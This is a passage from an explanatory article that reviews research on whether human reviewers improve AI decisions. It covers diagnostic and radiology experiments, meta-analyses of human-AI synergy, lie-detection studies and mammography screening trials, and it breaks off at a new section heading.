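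Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, no model can tell which half, and a doctor correctly judges 80 per cent of the patients in each half. The best a model can do is give everyone a probability of 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25. The covariance between the doctor's judgment and the disease is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so using the doctor's judgment lowers the error by 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, to 0.16.

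The researchers tried this by having eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists check 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6 per cent), all eight models gave only positive results, while the radiologists correctly cleared some of the healthy patients.

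It doesn't follow that the radiologists should have had the final say on these patients. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not, which gives these counts:

| | Correctly cleared | Wrongly cleared | Errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

Letting a radiologist override the models would have prevented one error at best, and with radiologist 2 it would have added nine. The radiologists' judgments were still informative. When radiologist 1 saw no collapse, the chance that the patient had one fell from 72 to 49 per cent, which is useful for deciding whom to examine further but hardly enough to reverse a diagnosis.

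The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer, so the three may have matched it partly because they share their colleagues' habits. The result also depends on the eight models tested, and a better model might separate the 148 patients without help. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions in the data, and the remaining two had too few cases to tell.

What a positive result means depends on what the cases in a group have in common:

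| Cases in a group share | The reviewer knows or notices something missing from |
|---|---|
| All the system's inputs | Any system that uses these inputs |
| The same appearance to a class of models | Any model in that class |
| The same output from one system | That system's output |

Matching cases on the system's output is enough to decide whether a reviewer could improve on the system already in use, and these matches are much easier to find than finer ones. When Alur and colleagues paired the bleeding patients on their risk score alone, the result for 500 pairs was almost the same, with 21 swaps increasing mistakes and 3 reducing them. A finer match is useful for deciding whether to invest in a better model instead.

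### From information to better decisions

A reviewer can pass these tests and still make decisions worse. Suppose the reviewer from the previous section, who catches 60 per cent of errors and overrides 5 per cent of correct judgments, checks a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If errors fall at random among cases with identical inputs, swapping the reviewer's decisions within each of 1,000 identical pairs would increase mistakes in about 22 pairs and reduce them in about one. The reviewer passes easily but raises the error rate from 2 to 5.7 per cent. ExpertTest shows that the reviewer's judgments contain information that could improve decisions, but the reviewer may use the wrong threshold for overriding the system.

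Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found this gap when they returned to the bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used 2,893 patients to form seven groups that no simple decision tree could divide further, and tested the result on the other 724. The physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within groups, but adding them to the prediction lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

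The researchers then looked at rules that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physician. One rule left only a single group to the physicians and automated 86 per cent of decisions. It cut admissions among patients who did not need a bed from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent, but it admitted only 97.4 per cent of those who did, below the 99 per cent minimum in medical guidelines. The researchers compared all 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients, so the rules that did best would probably do worse on new patients. The physicians admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so automating those decisions changed nothing.

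Economists and statisticians measure what information could contribute by its value: the best expected payoff with the information, minus the best expected payoff without it. For a reviewer, the relevant quantity is the value added to what the system already provides:

value added by the reviewer = best payoff using both judgments − best payoff using the system's judgment alone.

A reviewer's judgment can add a lot to an AI system's even if each is worthless alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent after a flag from either one, considered alone, but 83.1 per cent after a flag from both.

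Suppose that treating a healthy person is as bad as missing a sick one, so treatment makes sense only when the chance of illness is above 50 per cent. A flag from only the doctor or only the system doesn't raise the chance that high, so using either one alone means treating nobody and missing all 1,000 sick people in a population of a million. Treating everyone flagged by both reaches 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones, which leaves 510 missed cases and about 610 mistakes in total. Neither judgment reduces mistakes on its own, but using both prevents about 390 per million people.

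*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use records to estimate added value. To apply the method to a reviewer, an organisation trains one model to predict the outcome from the system's output and another to predict it from both the output and the reviewer's judgment. It then works out the best decision under each prediction and compares the payoffs, using cases that the models were not trained on. Unlike a p-value, the result is in units that the organisation can compare with the cost of review.

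Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays and found that radiologists' written reports and five AI models each added value to the other. The correct answers came from blood tests for heart problems, so radiologists could not gain simply by agreeing with one another. The researchers also reanalysed data from 5,524 people who tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI system's predictions held about 65 per cent of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgments held about 15 per cent. The judgments people made after seeing the predictions held only about 30 per cent, so people lost more than half the value of the predictions.

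People may gain little from a system even when researchers design it to use information that people lack. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then showed them predictions from one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them, which roughly doubled what its predictions could add to people's guesses. Yet people's average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with this model and by 6.0 with the other.

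People can waste information by counting it twice. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of giving a person an AI system's advice equals the value the advice adds minus a penalty for misusing it. They then model a person who treats the system's evidence as independent of their own when some of it is the same. For example, a doctor might read a test result, see that the AI's conclusion matches, and feel more certain, even though the AI's conclusion was based on the same test.

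How much harm this does depends on the overlap, the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. Suppose the person's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. If the overlap is one-quarter, the person with the AI does better than either alone until the AI's evidence is about 2.6 times as precise as the person's. If the overlap is two-thirds, this holds only when the AI's evidence is between 0.67 and 1.1 times as precise. Below that range the AI makes the person's decisions worse, and above it the AI does better alone. If the overlap is more than three-quarters, the combination is never best. In this model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always do at least as well as the AI alone.

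People rarely know how much the reviewer's information overlaps with the AI's, or how reliable each source is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) proves that a decision-maker can still guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, meaning that the two tend to err in opposite directions.

### Missing outcomes and small samples

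All these methods require knowing the right answer both for cases the reviewer confirmed and for cases they overrode. The decision often prevents anyone from learning that answer. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. The bleeding study largely avoids this problem because the researchers could see whether patients sent home came back, though only to the same hospital system.

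A decision may also change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to college advisers, replacing the expert's prediction with the adviser's action. Suppose an adviser helps one of two students with identical records, and that student does better. The adviser may have known something about the student, the help may have worked, or both, and the test cannot separate these explanations. The bleeding study has the same problem to some extent. Doctors may have treated an admitted patient for a bleed that would have stopped at home, which would make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided on treatment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The problem doesn't arise for camera reviewers, because cancelling a fine cannot change whether the driver was holding a phone.

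Finally, a reviewer can fail the test because the audit is too small. Alur and colleagues simulated pairs of cases in which the expert's two judgments always differed, and so did the outcomes, so every pair was informative. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60 per cent of the pairs. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75 per cent of them for the same chance of detection. Real review produces far fewer informative pairs. If a reviewer overrides 1 per cent of judgments, only about 20 in every 1,000 pairs will contain one override and one confirmation, and these count only if the system was right about one case and wrong about the other.

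## Which tasks gain from a human reviewer

Finding out which kinds of task tend to gain from a reviewer requires comparing many experiments, because an audit of one review step cannot show this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

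### Average results

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy or time, so the researchers converted their 370 comparisons to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average performance together − average performance of the baseline) / standard deviation between participants.

The full formula also shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If unaided people average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with an AI system average 75 per cent, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

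| Person and system together, compared with | All 370 comparisons | Person better alone (121) | System better alone (249) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | +0.40 | +0.74 |
| System alone | +0.30 (not significant) | +2.20 | −0.53 |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | +0.46 | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For a system that could act without review, the middle row matters most. Adding a person improved results a great deal where the person was the better judge, but worsened them where the system was better, as it was in two-thirds of the comparisons.

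Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose between options or gave a number, and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do as well or better.

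Correcting an AI's draft may not bring this benefit. In one of the experiments, people edited AI-written summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.8).

Two popular aids, explaining the AI's output and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference to synergy on average. Synergy was −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one. It was −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not. One possible reason is that an explanation can make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

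### Text, images, numbers and video

The supplement to the meta-analysis breaks the results down by the type of data that people and systems worked with. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Data | Comparisons | Compared with the better of the two | Compared with the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 164 | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) | +0.69 (0.23 to 1.16) |
| Text | 96 | −0.17 (−0.47 to 0.13) | +0.63 (0.01 to 1.26) |
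| Video | 8 | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.32) | +0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) |
| Several types | 78 | −0.55 (−0.85 to −0.25) | −0.34 (−0.66 to −0.02) |
| Numbers | 24 | −1.08 (−1.28 to −0.89) | −1.05 (−1.26 to −0.85) |

The two results for numbers are almost the same, which suggests that the system was more accurate than people in nearly all of those experiments. The results for images and text differ widely, so people must often have been more accurate there. The type of data may therefore matter mainly because it affects who is more accurate. That can change as systems improve, so a rule that people should review images and text but not numbers may not hold. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so their results cannot show whether this explanation is right.

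Some of the groups are also small. Each experiment contributed about 3.5 comparisons on average, so the 24 comparisons for numbers may come from only about seven experiments, and the eight for video from even fewer. Almost 98 per cent of the variation in synergy came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so an average is a poor guide to any particular task.

### Do better judges know when to trust themselves?

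Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*:

| Task | System alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
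| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Classifying satellite images | 73% | about 90% | No significant change |

Each participant judged 30 items with no AI, with an AI, or with an AI and warnings about its weaknesses. Each group had about 25 people for each task. The AI was a mock-up with scripted answers. It was right on 22 of the 30 items: 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but only two of five from one problem group and one of five from another. The researchers told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate. The warnings appeared on items from the problem groups and gave the AI's error rate on such items.

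The 69 and 90 per cent figures in the table seem to come from people who saw the warnings, since the confidence intervals for that group centre on gains of 14 and 8 percentage points over unaided people. Without warnings, the AI did not significantly improve overall accuracy on either task. On two woodpecker species that the AI often confused, people who saw its answers without a warning did worse than people with no AI. Participants could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart but trusted the AI anyway, so they needed more than skill at the task to know when to trust their own judgment.

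The satellite task doesn't support the explanation either. People had their largest advantage over the AI on this task, yet they gained nothing significant from it. Cabrera and colleagues point out that people who are already right 90 per cent of the time have little room to improve, so this result is weak evidence against the explanation.

The hotel review results suggest that people can fail to use good information about a system's errors. If an AI is right about only 20 per cent of a certain kind of review, and there are two possible answers, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who could not spot fakes could have followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer whenever a warning appeared. This person would have judged 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews correctly, or 87 per cent, compared with the 69 per cent that people achieved.

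A simpler explanation for the split in the meta-analysis is that people give their own opinion too much weight, as they did in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots. Suppose a person always gives their own impression twice the weight of the system's, and their errors are unrelated to the system's. If the person's sensitivity (d′) is 2 and the system's is 1, the combined sensitivity is (2 × 2 + 1 × 1)/√5 = 2.24, which is better than either alone. If the person's is 1 and the system's is 2, it is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/√5 = 1.79, which is worse than the system alone. The same weighting can therefore produce both results without any difference in self-knowledge.

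The number of possible answers may also matter. Participants had two options for hotel reviews and ten for birds. Across the meta-analysis, synergy was −0.53 for tasks with two options and +0.11 for tasks with several categories.

### Reviewing a lie detector

People are poor at detecting lies so, going by the meta-analysis, they should make a good lie detector worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge written statements about events such as car accidents and surgery. Each person read ten statements, saw a fictitious AI's rating of each on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, and then gave their own rating on the same scale. The AI was right either 89 or 54 per cent of the time.

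The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would score 0.5. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, that is a drop in d′ from about 1.8 to 1.0. With the less accurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI alone scored 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

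Participants were especially reluctant to accept accusations. With the more accurate AI, they moved its "lie" ratings an average of 17 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "true" ratings only about 3 points towards "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people avoid accusing others without good reason, which may be sensible if a false accusation does more harm than a missed lie. But leniency alone cannot explain the lower score. Softening every accusation by the same rule would leave the statements in the same order, so participants must also have made the order worse.

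The participants who changed the AI's ratings most also tended to believe they were better at detecting lies than it was. They rejected accusations more strongly when the AI expressed more confidence. The confidence levels were random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. The study therefore does not show what people would lose by ignoring an AI whose confidence is informative.

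### Combining independent answers

In these experiments, people saw the system's answer before giving their own. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), physicians and AI models answered separately. The researchers took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written cases. They then gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and used software to combine the answers.

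Physicians could list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each model listed five. The software matched different names for the same disease and gave each diagnosis a score:

score = sum over all sources of (weight of the source / rank on its list).

The weights depended on how accurate each model and the physicians as a group had been on a separate set of cases. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and heart failure second, while a physician with a weight of 1 lists heart failure first and asthma second. A first-place diagnosis gets the full weight and a second-place diagnosis gets half, so pneumonia scores 1.2, heart failure 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and asthma 0.5. Heart failure ranks first, although the more accurate source put pneumonia first and nobody noticed an error.

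Adding a single physician's answer improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a physician added something that another model often could not.

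Combining independent answers can work where review fails because the person answers without seeing the system's answer. A physician who reviews a plausible but wrong diagnosis may accept it and drop their own correct one. When answers are combined, past accuracy determines how much weight each one gets, so the physician doesn't have to judge whether the model or their own opinion is more reliable. There are also tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so two sources that are both wrong will rarely name the same disease, which makes agreement good evidence that they are right.

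Yes-or-no decisions lack this last advantage, since two wrong answers are always the same. If one person and one system each give only a yes or a no, a vote weighted by accuracy follows the more accurate of the two. Improving on that requires a measure of confidence or another judge. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. On six real datasets, including medical diagnoses, deepfakes and geopolitical forecasts, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

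Combining human and AI judgments can be more accurate than relying on a group of people but less accurate than relying on the AI alone. For example, two people and an AI system might decide by majority vote, with unrelated errors. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the people are right 70 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent, the majority is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, and it would be better to let the system decide.

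The diagnosis results also have limits. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, explains that the researchers simulated the groups and used written cases rather than real patients. No physician had to decide what to do with a combined list. The platform's editors may also have chosen cases for their teaching value, which could make the benefit look larger than it would be in everyday practice.

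### Newer evidence and stronger models

Most systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative AI, and models have improved greatly since. An update by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. It found augmentation of +0.53 and synergy of −0.35, much the same pattern as before. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9 per cent, included the AI's performance on its own, so most of this research cannot show whether a person improves on an unreviewed system.

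AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Synergy was greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike the earlier analysis, the update linked explanations to greater augmentation. That link does not show that explanations help people catch errors, because augmentation also rises when people copy a system that is better than they are.

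Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, against people recruited online. The questions covered factual research, science, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. People beat the model on only one of the eight sets of questions, by one question out of 60.

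The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to choose could have answered 77.8 per cent correctly. Software that chose according to how confident the model and the people said they were answered only 69.3 per cent correctly, largely because the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, while the model alone scored 37.7 per cent. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions that the model had answered wrongly, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Experts might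 have done better than these participants, especially on the science questions.

Stronger models will probably make synergy rarer. As systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers will be checking a system that is better than they are, which lowered performance in the meta-analysis. Combining independent answers may also help less. In the diagnosis study, adding physicians helped the worst model most and the best model least, and all five models are now old. Physicians can improve on a current model's answers only if it still misses diagnoses they would make.

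A referee for the 2024 meta-analysis objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that average performance is the wrong test in high-stakes work. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved because they fear rare, disastrous errors, and that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that preventing such errors could justify a reviewer who lowers average accuracy, and called for measures that account for the severity of each error.

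The objection is sound, but it depends on reviewers catching the rare errors, which these experiments can hardly test. If a system makes one disastrous error in 1,000 cases, only about 3 per cent of participants who judge 30 cases each would see one.

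## Medical images, case records and forecasts

In most of the experiments above, people saw only information that the system also had, so they could not add any. Reviewers at work often have information that the system lacks. A radiologist can read the patient's notes, a judge can question the defendant, and a sales planner may know that a big customer is about to leave. But people also misuse what they know, so extra information improves decisions only if it prevents more mistakes than its misuse causes.

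### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of side information and of AI predictions in the same experiment. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions:

| | No clinical history | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
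| No AI prediction | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| AI prediction | X-ray and AI | X-ray, AI and history |

The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. A patient's history can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without such a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

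Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases each, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read each of 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's judgment of the same case.

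Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly follow up the patients whom a radiologist has flagged. The researchers therefore measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, who estimated the probability of each condition from every patient's X-ray and history. A condition counted as present if their average estimate exceeded 50 per cent.

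On the two broad findings the researchers analysed, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, and a statistically optimal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's judgment reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgment added information. The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' stated probability and the experts' verdict by 4 per cent, but the AI's predictions made no significant difference, with or without the history.

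Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions 18 per cent closer to the AI's. Their average performance did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions improved radiologists' assessments when the AI gave a condition a low probability, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent. About 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

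### Counting the same shadow twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise a probability. It works with log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before).

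Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly would give both full weight (b = d = 1), and would count as evidence from the AI only what its prediction added to their own reading. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (b) and their own a weight of 0.88 (d). People similarly underweighted the good decision aid in the experiments with coloured dots.

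Underweighting the AI's evidence cannot explain the harm by itself, because moving part of the way towards the right answer is still better than not moving at all. The radiologists also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and this mistake can move someone away from the right answer.

Suppose a condition affects 20 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance at 60 per cent, and the AI then gives 40 per cent. A radiologist who forgets that the AI has seen the same patch will compare its 40 per cent with the usual 20 and take it as a further sign of disease. Before seeing the AI, the radiologist's odds were 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The AI's apparent evidence is (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) = 2.67. With the estimated weights, the new odds are

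1.5^0.88 × 2.67^0.26 = 1.84,

which is a probability of 65 per cent. But if the AI usually gives about 60 per cent to patches this hazy, then 40 per cent means that something in this image looks less suspicious than usual, and the radiologist should have become less worried.

The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their own probability on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered it. The researchers also grouped the judgments by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap. The average error, measured as the gap from the experts' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22.

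| Treating the AI's evidence as independent would push the radiologist | Share of judgments | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| The right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| The wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to work out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. Radiologists did better when they did not see the prediction in cases where the AI was unsure. Seeing the predictions also slowed their readings by about 4 per cent. The best policy therefore assigned most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

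The share of cases people should handle depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, one of the two findings, the AI should decide almost every case if a human reading costs $10 and a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, people should handle 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists would be worth much more if they combined the evidence correctly. At $10,000 per miss, the best policy would then have them work with the AI on about 79 per cent of cases.

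These shares come from one old model and from radiologists who had seen only 50 examples of its output beforehand. Longer training for the radiologists might correct the double counting, but the experiment did not test this. A newer system that reads the notes as well as the image would also leave the radiologist with less extra information to add.

### What mammography trials compare

Breast screening has produced much larger studies, but most measure the AI's contribution rather than the radiologist's. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring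 images.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings, after the last mammogram seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 82 women against 93 according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, since a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

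Screening detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8 per cent in the other group (262 of 355), a significant difference. Most of the difference comes from the additional cancers that screening found rather than from the smaller number it missed. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, screening would still have detected 78.4 per cent of its cancers (338 of 431). Some of the additional cancers might have become dangerous later and others never, and two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish them.

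Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a breast radiologist says that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, but that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The benefit may not carry over to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American study in such a setting that found no significant change in detection or recalls when radiologists used an AI tool.

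In both arms of the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. The trial shows that a screening programme with AI can manage with fewer human readings, but it cannot show what the remaining reader contributes. Measuring that contribution would require a third group of women whose mammograms only the AI read.

### Mammograms read by AI alone

Few studies include that comparison. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies that built AI into screening. Only four reported how the AI performed alone, and the reviewers left those results out of their pooled averages because no clinic screens with AI alone.

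One of the four was a Swedish study of 55,581 women, which Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed every mammogram. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the two radiologists together found 250 of the 269 cancers detected, one radiologist with the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. Sossavi and colleagues give recall rates (the share of women called back for more tests) of 2.93 per cent for the two radiologists and 1.55 per cent for the AI. On these figures, the two radiologists found four more cancers than the AI alone but recalled nearly twice as many women. The study counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged, so the error rates leave out any cancers that all three missed.

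A newer study avoids this by waiting to see who developed cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up:

| | AI alone | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 54.1% | 43.7% |
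| Healthy women cleared | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.51 |

The shares of cancers flagged are low because the totals include cancers doctors found only later, some of which may not have been visible at the time. The d′ values, calculated here from the two rates, indicate that the AI told the two groups apart somewhat better and did not merely flag more readily.

The mammograms were mostly from 2016. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system in the background at two of the services in 2023 and 2024, it at first flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. Machines, readers and patients had changed since the researchers collected the data they used to set the system's threshold. The researchers noticed the problem within about two weeks by looking at overall recall rates, then raised the threshold. Reviewing individual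 mammograms might have stopped many of the needless recalls, but it would not have corrected the threshold that caused them.

### Reviewers who overruled the AI

The best evidence of what human reviewers add to this system comes from a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). It used the records of 45,602 women and replaced the second of two human readers with the AI. British screening services send disagreements, and in some places every proposed recall, to arbitration, where further readers make the final decision. In the study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases from the human and AI procedures. They could see the AI's marks and the earlier readers' opinions.

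The AI had wrongly flagged 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the pairs correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them, a catch rate of 74 per cent. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer or later developed it. About 96 per cent of these 2,400 overrides were right, so the review greatly reduced the number of errors.

It also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early:

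| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by first reader or AI | Still flagged after arbitration | Flagged after arbitration with two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

The pairs spared about 25 healthy women a needless recall for each correct flag they dismissed, so their overrides did net harm only if dismissing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would say it is. However, the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers whose location the researchers knew, so a recall might not have found the tumour. Excluding those 36 raises the threshold to about 40 times.

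Reviewers could compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not use, and this may have contributed to these mistakes. Earlier images were available for 75 per cent of the 93 wrongly dismissed cases, but for 51 per cent of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have dismissed a mark because the breast had not changed, or because they knew that the AI had not seen the earlier images. The comparison may have helped reviewers reject many false flags too, but the study doesn't report this effect separately.

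Another trial, in Spain, went further. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women and compared standard reading by two radiologists with a procedure in which nobody read the mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose by 14.8 per cent, more than the trial's limit allowed. Human reading of the low-risk mammograms seems to have been close to a formality, although the trial changed too much at once to measure this separately.

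### The professor with the broken leg

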